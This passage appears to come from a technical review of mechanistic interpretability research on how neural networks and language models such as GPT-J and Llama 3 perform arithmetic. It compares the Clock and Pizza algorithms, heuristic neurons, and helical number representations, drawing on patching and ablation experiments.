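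He et al. provide causal evidence that the absolute value matters. Their network also adds its two inputs before they reach the neurons. ReLU(x) equals (x + |x|)/2, so they tested its two parts separately by replacing ReLU after training. The network still got every sum right with |x|, but with x its accuracy fell to 4%, which is chance for their modulus of 23.

### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to distinguish the algorithms. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how an output score responds to a small change in a's vector and to the same change in b's. If the network only averages the vectors, the two responses are identical and the measure is 1. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing a's vector depends on b, so the responses generally differ.

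Distance irrelevance measures whether the right answer's score depends on a − b. It is the variation in that score among pairs with the same difference, divided by the variation among all pairs. In the Pizza algorithm, a − b largely determines the score, so distance irrelevance is low.

They also intervened on the token vectors, keeping only some of the circles:

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
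|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

The constant-attention network's accuracy with a single circle was 32.8%, and it dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. That formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

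Zhong and colleagues then trained networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. Among those with circular token vectors, the measurements shifted from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had circular vectors. In others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

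### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, that networks with constant and with ordinary attention use the same algorithm, and that the pure Clock does not arise in practice. They trained 703 networks of each kind and examined the inputs to the neurons. If attention had already computed the angle of the sum, those inputs should form a circle. The inputs mostly formed a filled disc, as averages of two points on a circle do. They also formed a disc for a frequency group in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, where two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation.

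Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that neither of the earlier measures always separates the two kinds of network. But in their own figures, the two kinds differ by 0.77 in gradient symmetricity and by only 0.21 in distance irrelevance, on a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions. A network that only averaged its inputs would score close to 1 on gradient symmetricity, and many networks with ordinary attention don't. They acknowledge that attention contributes a weak multiplication, which a few neurons reflect. This evidence suggests that networks with ordinary attention combine averaging with some multiplication.

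McCracken and colleagues argue for a single algorithm at a more abstract level. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, such as 37, 45 and 53 in the earlier example, and the right answer is the one that all frequencies favour. This description fits both Clock and Pizza because it does not specify how the network combines the two angles.

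So the disagreement is partly about how much detail an algorithm's description should include. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues more generally that one circuit can have several valid interpretations at different levels of abstraction. Papers also still differ in how they use the terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites Clock and Pizza as separate solutions and also cites the later work that unifies them, while *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the network of Nanda and colleagues as running the Clock algorithm.

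### Why circles are not enough

Finding the expected representation did not identify the procedure that uses it, because the constant-attention network and the ordinary network both represent numbers as points on circles. A probe for those circles would succeed on either network. This matters for pretrained language models because researchers have found signs of Clock-like addition in them too.

The form of a network's output can also be misleading about its algorithm. Yip and colleagues studied a network whose constant attention prevented it from forming products in the attention layer, yet the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in its logits and the Pizza formula only 86%. This happened because most neurons had a weaker second component at twice their main frequency, which boosts the right answer just where the Pizza scores are weak.

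Even the frequency ablations can't distinguish the Clock procedure from the Pizza procedure. The extra factor in the Pizza formula averages about 0.64 over all values of a − b. Keeping only the key frequencies would remove most of the variation around that average, leaving 0.64 × cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock formula scaled down. A Pizza network should therefore pass this test as well. The ablations show that the output depends on particular frequencies, but identifying the procedure requires a test on which the two give different results, such as gradient symmetricity or the accuracy of a single circle.

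*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) reports a more extreme case in another arithmetic transformer, which is prompted to output a specified digit of the result. The network contained representations resembling the quotients that a natural algorithm would compute as intermediate steps. Interventions showed that the circuit producing the answer bypassed these representations and used information from earlier in the network.

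## Arithmetic in Llama 3: answers from many narrow rules

Unlike the modular-addition networks, which learned a single task, a pretrained language model learns arithmetic from general text, so researchers first had to find which parts of the model do it. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used activation patching to trace the path from the numbers to the answer.

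### From the numbers to the answer

Researchers asked GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" They then replaced the output of each MLP and each attention layer, one token at a time, with its value from a question about other numbers. The largest effects came from the first MLP at the number tokens, and from attention layers 11–18 and the MLPs around layer 20 at the last token.

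One explanation is that attention carries the numbers to the last token and the MLPs there work out the answer. But those MLPs might only be passing the numbers on. To check, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the patching with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component that holds the numbers should still have an effect, whereas replacing one stored 32 with another should have almost none. They measured the late MLPs' share of the effect of all MLPs:

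share = Σ log(1 + E), late MLPs at the last token / Σ log(1 + E), all MLPs at all tokens

E is the relative change in probabilities that Nikankin and colleagues later adopted. In GPT-J, the late MLPs' share of the effect was 40.2% when the answers differed and 4.4% when they were the same. Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic showed similar drops. The attention layers with the largest effects stayed much the same in both conditions, so they appear to carry the numbers, while the late MLPs appear to add the answer.

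The late MLPs matter less when the model only has to repeat a number. For questions like "Paul has 5 apples and 3 pens. How many pens does Paul have?", their share was 8.7%. These experiments located the calculation but did not show how the MLPs do it.

### The circuit in Llama 3 8B

Nikankin and colleagues took up that problem in 2024, mainly in Llama 3 8B, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their prompts combined two numbers from 0 to 300 with one of the four basic operators, and they built the circuit using prompts that the model answered correctly.

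The researchers found the circuit by patching each component in turn. Its faithfulness averages 0.96, and it contains all the MLPs but few attention heads. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needs 20 and has the lowest faithfulness, at 0.90. Three of the heads serve all four operators. They copy information to the equals sign, one from the first number, one from the operator and one from the second number. The circuit worked just as well when the researchers stopped the numbers and the operator from receiving anything from earlier tokens. Each head therefore copies information about a single token, and the model combines the two numbers only at the equals sign.

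By then, the first MLP has added useful information to each number's representation. One of its neurons responds to numbers that end in 8, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers near 17 or 170.

Nikankin and colleagues then patched the neurons of the middle and late MLPs one at a time and found that very few had a large effect. Faithfulness remained high when they kept only the 200 most influential neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. Because the important neurons differ between operators, each operator had its own set of 3,200 neurons across 16 layers.

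### Matching neurons to rules

To see what a neuron responds to, they plotted its activation for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots show simple patterns, such as a diagonal band where the answer falls in a certain range, or stripes where one of the numbers is even. From these plots they defined five kinds of rule:

- A number or the answer lies in a range, such as 150 to 180.
- It leaves a certain remainder, such as 0 when divided by 2.
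- It has certain digits, such as an 8 at the end.
- The two numbers are equal.
- The answer belongs to a small set, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8 (for division only).

A program then compared every neuron with every rule. If k prompts fit a rule, the program took the k prompts on which the neuron was most active and counted how many of them fit. It assigned the rule to the neuron if at least 60% did. For example, about 4,200 of the subtraction prompts have an answer from 150 to 180, so a neuron matched that rule if about 2,500 or more of its top 4,200 prompts had an answer in that range. For rules about the answer, the program also took into account how strongly the neuron's output favours the correct answer. It found at least one rule for 91% of the 3,200 neurons.

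That percentage depends heavily on which rules people think to include. The remainder rules alone include 83 possibilities for each number and for the answer. Some rules are also easy to match by chance. Because half of all numbers are even, a neuron that had nothing to do with whether the first number is even would still score about 50% on that rule. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to the 320 most influential addition neurons in Llama 3 8B, but included only rules about a single digit of the answer. They could label just 20% of the neurons, which doesn't contradict the 91% because they used a narrower set of rules.

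### How the rules pick out 158

The example below shows how four such rules could determine the answer to "226 - 68 =". The 150–180 rule comes from a neuron in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B, and the other three are of kinds that Nikankin and colleagues found. Each number gets one point for every rule it fits.

| Rule for the answer | 153 | 156 | 158 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 150 to 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
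| Even | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Only 158 fits all four. In the model, the points are additions to the logits. Their sizes vary, and many more neurons contribute.

The rules in the table describe when each neuron fires, but they don't explain the difficult step of detecting the pattern. A neuron that fires when the answer is even, for example, must already have information about both 226 and 68. Other neurons detect simpler patterns. One in layer 16 responds when the second number ends in 8, as 68 does, and the numbers it promotes most have no obvious connection to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that such neurons supply information for later neurons to use.

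### Removing the rules

The researchers tested the account with two kinds of ablation. In one, they set all of a chosen rule's neurons to zero, then tested the model on 100 sums that fit the rule and 100 that didn't. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the sums that fit, and by less on the others. The model still got most of the matching sums right, as expected if several other rules also support each answer. Some neurons also don't activate on sums that fit their rule, so setting them to zero has no effect on those sums.

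In the other test, they started from a particular sum and removed neurons from all the rules that fit it. As a control, they removed the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit. This is a good control because both groups matter for arithmetic. Removing the matching neurons did far more harm, in both Llama 3 8B and 70B. When Du and colleagues ablated their 320 addition neurons, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 0.3%, while ablating 320 random neurons left it at 92.1%. But most random neurons have little to do with arithmetic, so that result is weaker evidence about individual rules.

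However, the second result is less surprising given how the neurons were selected. A neuron is labeled with a rule about the answer partly because it raises the logits of correct answers that fit the rule. Removing the neurons that support 158 should therefore make 158 less likely, whatever mechanism they belong to.

In a harder test, Du and colleagues tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. To change its answer to "120 + 16 =" from 136 to 137, they set the 50 most important neurons for answers ending in 6 to zero, and set the 50 most important neurons for answers ending in 7 to their average activation on such answers. Across all pairs of digits, this produced the intended units digit in 81.4% of cases. The same method produced the intended tens digit in 68.1%.

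The success rate varied with the distance between the digits. Changing a final 0 to a 1 worked in 98.6% of cases and to a 9 in 93.4%, but changing it to a 4 worked in only 29.9%. Ten unrelated rules for the units digit would not explain why changes to neighbouring digits work more often. The pattern suggests that the digits form a circle, with 9 next to 0, and Du and colleagues suspect a link to the proposal that models represent numbers on a helix.

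### Why some sums go wrong

Llama 3 8B is accurate but not perfect, and GPT-J and Pythia are much worse:

| Model | + | − | × | ÷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

(Division ignores remainders, so the answer to half of the division prompts is 0. This flatters the weaker models.)

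Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had slightly more matching neurons on average, which is evidence against the idea that errors occur because too few rules cover some sums. Total support for the correct answer was slightly lower in the sums the model got wrong. This explains little, since a model gives a wrong answer precisely when that answer has more support than the correct one. Knowing which neurons supported the wrong answer, and why, would be more informative.

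### The rules during training

Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B to see whether a language model also replaces its first solution during training, as the modular-addition network did. The copies ran from step 23,000, when the model first did reasonably well at arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000.

They found no such replacement. The neurons in the final set took on their rules gradually. On average, the neurons in the earlier copies that already had their final rules accounted for 79% of what all the rule neurons contributed. Ablating 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so there was no sign of a separate mechanism that could do the sums without them.

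Pythia is a weak model for this purpose because even at the end of training it got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. The experiment therefore shows how a mostly unsuccessful mechanism developed, and Llama 3 may have learned differently.

### Narrow rules or parts of a procedure

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these models use neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised table of sums. The evidence against a table is good, since a neuron such as the one for 150–180 helps with thousands of different sums. Their case against an algorithm is weaker, because a general procedure with imprecise parts would also make mistakes. As with Othello-GPT, finding a narrow rule for each neuron doesn't rule out an algorithm either.

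The paper notes two limits. People defined the categories, so the method can find only patterns that people recognise. The models also read numbers like 226 as single tokens, whereas the methods taught in school work on separate digits, so a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows that the way numbers are split into tokens affects the representations that develop in models trained on addition from scratch. When an answer spans several tokens, the model has to compute each one as a sum modulo 1,000, and it develops circular number representations. When the answer is one token, several strategies work, and the choice of training algorithm affects which representation develops.

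Llama 3 might also separate the digits internally. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for groups of neurons that respond to the digits in one column, such as 7 + 1 in the units of 347 + 231. They then patched one group at a time. Patching the units group from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should give 573, which is the answer to neither sum. These are the shares of cases in which Llama 3 8B switched to exactly the predicted answer:

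| Patched group | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 51% | 49% |
| Tens | 33% | 19.5% |
| Hundreds | 68.5% | 51% |

So the digits are at least partly separate inside the model. Baeumel and colleagues also found that the neurons' narrow rules tended to match their digit groups. For example, a neuron for even answers belonged to the units group, and one for answers from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. They suggest that the rules may be fragments of a digit-by-digit procedure, though they base this on a small, informal survey of neurons.

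The groups are also very large, averaging around 60% of the neurons in a layer, so these patches are much less precise than those of Nikankin and colleagues. The groups don't seem to handle carrying. When the new units digits added up to more than 9, the patch usually changed the units digit without raising the tens digit by one, so something else in the model must do the carrying.

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), gives better evidence for an organised procedure. They used DAS to find the part of the residual stream that holds the answer in Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly newer model. Only 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP write strongly to it. Setting those neurons to zero reduced addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

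Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Individually, they look like remainder rules. For instance, a neuron with period 2 distinguishes odd sums from even ones. But neurons with the same period also work as a group. They write vectors in one plane, and the total of these vectors points in a direction that encodes the sum's remainder. For 18 + 4 = 22, the groups with periods 5 and 20 both point to a remainder of 2. This short description covers all 28 neurons and applies to sums in general.

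Feucht and colleagues also help to explain how a neuron can detect a property of the answer. In Llama models, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms, each computed from the residual stream. On questions such as "It is currently 15:00. What time will it be in six hours?", one neuron's first term responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its second responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. Their product therefore depends on both inputs. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, each term responds to a different input in this way on questions about months, weekdays and hours. On plain sums, both terms respond to both numbers.

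The same neurons can each act as a narrow rule and together carry out a general procedure. "Bag" is probably too loose a description of addition in Llama 3. The 28 neurons are still only part of the mechanism. With the rest of layer 18 removed, most of the extra errors occurred when both numbers were large, and the circuit described by Nikankin and colleagues includes important neurons in many other layers.

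Neither of these later studies covers multiplication or division. In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng et al. argue that models learn shortcuts for multiplication rather than the algorithm, starting with ones that need only a few of the input tokens and adding more complex ones as training continues. The description of arithmetic as a bag of heuristics may well be more accurate for multiplication.

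### Symbols, words and code

If the important neurons responded only to the layout of "226 - 68 =", the same subtraction in a story should use different neurons. Stolfo and colleagues had already compared digits with number words in one layer of GPT-J. Half of the 400 most influential dimensions of the MLP's output were the same for both, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, extended the comparison to bare symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. When the researchers replaced the other late-layer neurons with their averages, the shared neurons preserved most of the faithfulness on addition and subtraction.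 Removing only the shared neurons quickly reduced faithfulness, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues then took arithmetic problems that Llama 3 8B solved in one format but not in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats use the same circuit and that the failures come from its activations.

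The result shows that activations from a word problem or a piece of code work in a bare sum, but it is weaker evidence about why the sum failed. In the successful run, the model has already worked out the answer, and these neurons write it into the residual stream. Copying their activations may just transfer the finished answer, even if the original error occurred earlier, for example when attention brought the numbers to the last token.

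The neurons' rules also varied more across formats than their importance did. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B that could be labelled had exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats, ranging from 20.1% for multiplication to 53.9% for addition. That is far above chance, and partial overlap was much more common. Still, a rule found with bare symbols may describe only some of what a neuron does.

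Feucht and colleagues found that the model uses their 28 neurons even more widely. When they patched the answer state from "What is six months after August?" into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, because August is the eighth month. When they patched from "6+8=" into a question about months, it tended to answer February. The model apparently adds the numbers first, then converts the total to a month.

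### A forecast from 2024

Nikankin and colleagues suggested in 2024 that improving models' mathematics might require fundamental changes to training and architectures, not just adjustments to a finished model's activations. Their results gave some reason to doubt that a new architecture was necessary. GPT-J got 23% of additions right and Llama 3 8B got 97%, although both are transformers and appeared to use the same kind of mechanism.

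Later results also show that a trained model can do better at arithmetic than its performance on bare symbols suggests. Without changing the model, Naganna and colleagues raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiplication from 75.4% to 96.9% by writing the problems as Python code instead of symbols. They also corrected many errors by copying in activations from another run, but that run must already have the right answer.

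Language models have become far better at mathematics since 2024, and changes in training have contributed a great deal, which is consistent with the forecast. But many newer models write out intermediate steps or use a calculator, so they don't have to answer a hard sum in a single pass. Their progress doesn't show whether the mechanism within a pass has changed.

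## Addition as rotation: numbers on a helix in GPT-J

Nikankin and colleagues described arithmetic neuron by neuron. Other researchers studied how models represent numbers in the residual stream. In several pretrained models, they found circles like those in the modular-addition networks. This is surprising at first, because ordinary addition doesn't wrap around to zero.

### Approximate size and exact remainders

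Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93." They converted each layer's output into logits to see which numbers it promoted. One MLP promoted every even number, another promoted numbers with the right last digit, and most gave extra weight to numbers near the answer, 108.

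They then used a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence of values as a sum of regular waves. The prominent fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2 can peak at every even number, and one of period 10 at every number ending in 8. A slow wave with a period of 520 has one broad peak near 108, but not exactly on it. Adding the five strongest waves was enough to single out 108. Components that repeat like this as a number increases are called Fourier features.

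To test whether the model needs them, Zhou and colleagues removed either the slow waves, with periods above about 10, or the fast ones. The intact model got 99.7% of its test sums right. These are the accuracies after each removal:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing the slow waves from the MLPs produced answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Removing the fast waves from attention produced errors smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly works out exact remainders. But removing the fast waves from both did much more damage than removing them from attention alone, so the MLPs must also supply some information about remainders.

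These results come from a model that Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned on addition, which may have affected how the computation is divided among its layers. They found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2 without fine-tuning, after giving each model four worked examples. Of GPT-J's errors, 93% were multiples of 10.

The wave-like features seem to come from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, it did not develop them, and its answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 reached 54% accuracy when trained from scratch and 100% when it started with the number vectors of a pretrained model.

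A periodic pattern alone is weak evidence that a model can use remainders. *Convergent Evolution* shows that the same pattern appears in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger period-10 pattern in its number vectors than a transformer trained on the same text, yet a linear probe could not read a number's last digit from the LSTM's vectors better than chance. The average vectors for numbers ending in 3 and in 4 may differ even when the individual vectors overlap too much to separate. Probes did succeed on pretrained transformers of many sizes, but showing that a model uses the information they read requires an intervention.

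### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran such interventions on GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning them. They used all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, compared with 23% in the tests by Nikankin and colleagues, which used larger numbers. Starting the prompt with "Output ONLY a number" also helped.

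Their hypothesis is that the residual stream at a number's token is approximately

h(a) = C · B(a)

where B(a) lists nine values: the number a itself, and the cosine and sine of the angle 360° × a/T for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a table of fitted weights that turns these nine values into a full activation. With one period, the points would form an ordinary helix, going round a circle while also moving along a line. Here four circles share one line.

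For 7 + 6 = 13, the nine values (in the order line, then cosine and sine for periods 2, 5, 10 and 100) are

B(7) = [7, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, 0.90, 0.43]

B(6) = [6, 1, 0, 0.31, 0.95, −0.81, −0.59, 0.93, 0.37]

B(13) = [13, −1, 0, −0.81, −0.59, −0.31, 0.95, 0.68, 0.73]

The pattern is easier to see in the angles:

| Component | 7 | 6 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Period 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° |
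| Period 5 | 144° | 72° | 216° |
| Period 10 | 252° | 216° | 108° |
| Period 100 | 25.2° | 21.6° | 46.8° |

In every row, the first two entries add up to the third. At period 10, the sum is 468°, a full turn plus 108°. But adding the two lists of nine values gives the correct result only for the linear entry. The first period-5 entry, for example, would be −0.81 + 0.31 = −0.50, but the correct value for 13 is −0.81. The model therefore has to combine angles to get the helix of 13 from the helices of 7 and 6, and Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that it does this with a form of the Clock algorithm.

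Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether adding positions along a straight line, without circles, would work with GPT-J's own number representations. The line fitted these representations very well (R² = 0.997), but adding along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that small deviations lead to the wrong answer, whereas they are on opposite sides of the period-2 circle.

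### Replacing an activation with a formula

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in a vector computed from the fitted formula instead of a real activation. Suppose the model is given 40 + 6. They overwrite the residual stream at the token for 40 with C · B(7), then measure how much the logit of 13 rises. If the formula captures what the model uses, the rise should be close to the rise from patching in the real activation from 7 + 6.

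They compared the helix with two other nine-part approximations. One was a polynomial in a. The other kept the first nine principal components of the true activation, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. This is a demanding comparison because the components contain measured values, while the helix is calculated from the number alone. They also repeated the test on five other tasks. The table gives the average rise in the correct answer's logit at the layer where each method worked best:

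| Task | True activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix produced 86% of the full effect. The circles without the line reached 6.83, so they accounted for most of the effect.

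A curve with this many adjustable weights might fit almost anything, so Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a control in which they shuffled the numbers before fitting the helix. Patching in the resulting helix had no meaningful effect. They also fitted the original helix to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest, where it still did better than the principal components. Removing only the helix's dimensions from the residual stream hurt addition about as much as removing the entire state at that layer. These results are good evidence that GPT-J relies on the helix when it adds.

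The helix did worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation x − a = 0. Solving that equation only requires GPT-J to repeat a, so its representation of a number must contain something useful that the helix leaves out.

### From two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, adds in four steps:

1. It represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
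2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLPs 14–18, with some help from attention, use them to build the helix of a + b.
4. MLPs 19–27 and a few late attention heads read this helix and raise the logit of the answer.

The evidence for the second step comes from patching individual heads. Of the model's 448 heads, 20 accounted for about 84% of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of these carried the helices of a and b, five carried the helix of the sum to the output, and four did some of both.

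To distinguish the MLPs that build the sum from those that read it, Kantamneni and Tegmark measured how much of each MLP's effect reaches the logits directly, without passing through later components. MLPs 14–18 act mostly through later components, and the helix of a + b describes their outputs increasingly well with each layer. From layer 19 on, more of the MLPs' effect is direct. In the fine-tuned model that Zhou and colleagues studied, by contrast, attention did much of the exact computation.

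The neurons show a similar change at layer 19. About 1% of them, 4,587 in all, were enough to answer 80% of the prompts when the rest were set to their average activations. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to each of these neurons as a sum of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b, with the same four periods as the helix. The waves in a and b matter most before layer 19, after which those in a + b matter most. Replacing the neurons' real inputs with these formulas preserved roughly 75% of the model's performance. A similar replacement in the modular-addition network raised its loss by only 3%, so the account of GPT-J is much less complete.

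### Does the model add the angles?

There is strong evidence that GPT-J has a helix for each operand and later one for the sum, but much weaker evidence that it computes the sum by rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate this step. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities behind the Clock algorithm, but note that the Pizza algorithm reaches the same result differently.

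A helix for the sum would also appear if the model found the answer another way. For example, it could look up 7 + 6 in a memorised table and then store 13 in the format it uses for every number. The last token would then hold the helix of 13, and patching it would work just as well. The waves in the neurons' inputs make a simple table less likely, but they don't show that the neurons add angles.

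A more direct test would rotate one operand on a single circle. If the model adds angles, rotating 7 by 72° on its period-5 circle should rotate the sum by 72° on the sum's period-5 circle, whatever the other operand is.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, had done similar work on Llama 3 8B, proposing a separate circle for each decimal digit. Their circle for the units digit is the same as the period-10 circle. Their circle for the tens digit differs from the period-100 circle because it puts 30 and 37 at the same point, while the period-100 circle puts them 25° apart. They gave the model prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit halfway round its circle. For the tens digit, this should change the answer to 325.

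The edit produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a number close to it in about half. An edit based on a straight-line representation succeeded less than 1% of the time. So the circles affect the model's answer, but other information about the number probably survives the edit. The second number was always 0, so the experiment could not show how the model combines two angles.

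Feucht and colleagues located the combining step more precisely in Llama 3.1 8B. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, they could swap either input separately with over 95% accuracy just before the MLP in layer 18. After that MLP, they could no longer swap the inputs cleanly, but they could swap the result. They also set the circles to a chosen sum. For "four months after March", setting the sum to 6 instead of 7 tended to change the answer from July to June.

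However, this worked only after they made the circles ten times their natural size. A change that large may overwhelm other information that would normally affect the answer. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language companion to the study, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

The case for rotation is weaker in Llama for another reason. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix of a + b described Llama 3.1 8B's last-token state less well than GPT-J's. They suspect this is because Llama's neurons multiply two terms, which could allow other algorithms. But adding angles requires multiplication too, so the same design could make rotation easier.

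### Editing digits in Llama 3

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) studied what happens after Llama 3 8B has brought the numbers together at the last token. The prompts were sums with three-digit answers, which the model outputs as a single token. Yan copied the whole state at the last token from one sum to another. Copying at layer 16 or earlier never transferred the answer, and copying at layer 17 or later always did. Copying the states at all the other tokens showed the opposite pattern.

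Attention is also unnecessary after this point. Switching off attention from layer 18 onward left accuracy at 99.9% or higher, while switching it off from layer 16 or earlier destroyed accuracy. The paper gives conflicting results for layer 17. By this boundary, the last token has received all the information needed for the sum, though the model may not complete the sum there. Feucht and colleagues' results place the addition slightly later, in layer 18 of the closely related Llama 3.1.

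Yan then edited single digits of the answer. To change 423 to 453, the edit removes a direction for a tens digit of 2 and adds one for a tens digit of 5:

h′ = h − βu₂ + αu₅

Each direction is the average activation for sums with that tens digit minus the average for other sums. The edit works when Yan takes these averages only from sums with the same hundreds digit as the sum being edited. For example, directions learned from sums in the 700s mostly fail on 423.

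The failed directions work again after a suitable rotation. For each pair of contexts, Yan fitted one rotation that lines up all the digit directions from the first context with those from the second. Edits with the rotated directions succeeded almost as often as edits with directions learned in the second context. A random rotation or one fitted for a different context did not help.

The recovery is unsurprising, because Yan fits the rotation using directions already learned in the target context, and the rotated directions end up almost identical to those. The more informative finding is that a single rotation fits every digit. Rotations preserve angles, so the whole arrangement of digits turns without changing shape.

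Yan's rotation relates a digit's encoding in one context to its encoding in another, whereas the Clock algorithm uses rotation to add two numbers. The two may be connected, since number circles would also produce a rotation between contexts. On a period-100 circle, the step from 23 to 24 points in a direction 36° away from the step from 13 to 14. On a period-20 circle, the two steps point in opposite directions. A direction learned from one group of numbers would then work on the other only after being rotated. Yan did not test whether this explains the effect.

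### Rotation or heuristics

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes research on addition in language models as split between those who find an algorithm and those who find heuristics. For single neurons, the difference is often one of vocabulary. Most of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found have a counterpart on the helix:

| Rule for the answer | Position on the helix |
|---|---|
| Even | One of two points at period 2 |
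| Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | One of five points at period 5 |
| Ends in 8 | One of ten points at period 10 |
| From 150 to 180 | An arc at period 100 and a stretch of the line |

A neuron that responds to one region of the helix will seem to follow a narrow rule. If it responds to several circles at once, it will seem to follow several rules, and Naganna and colleagues note that arithmetic neurons can take part in more than one heuristic.

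The accounts differ on whether the neurons are organised. In a loose bag of rules, each neuron could work without the others, but adding angles requires the neurons for each period to work together. The groups that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 do work together. For instance, one of the two period-2 neurons responds when an even and an odd number give an odd sum. The other responds only when both numbers are even, so it misses the even sums of two odd numbers. Setting both to zero shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

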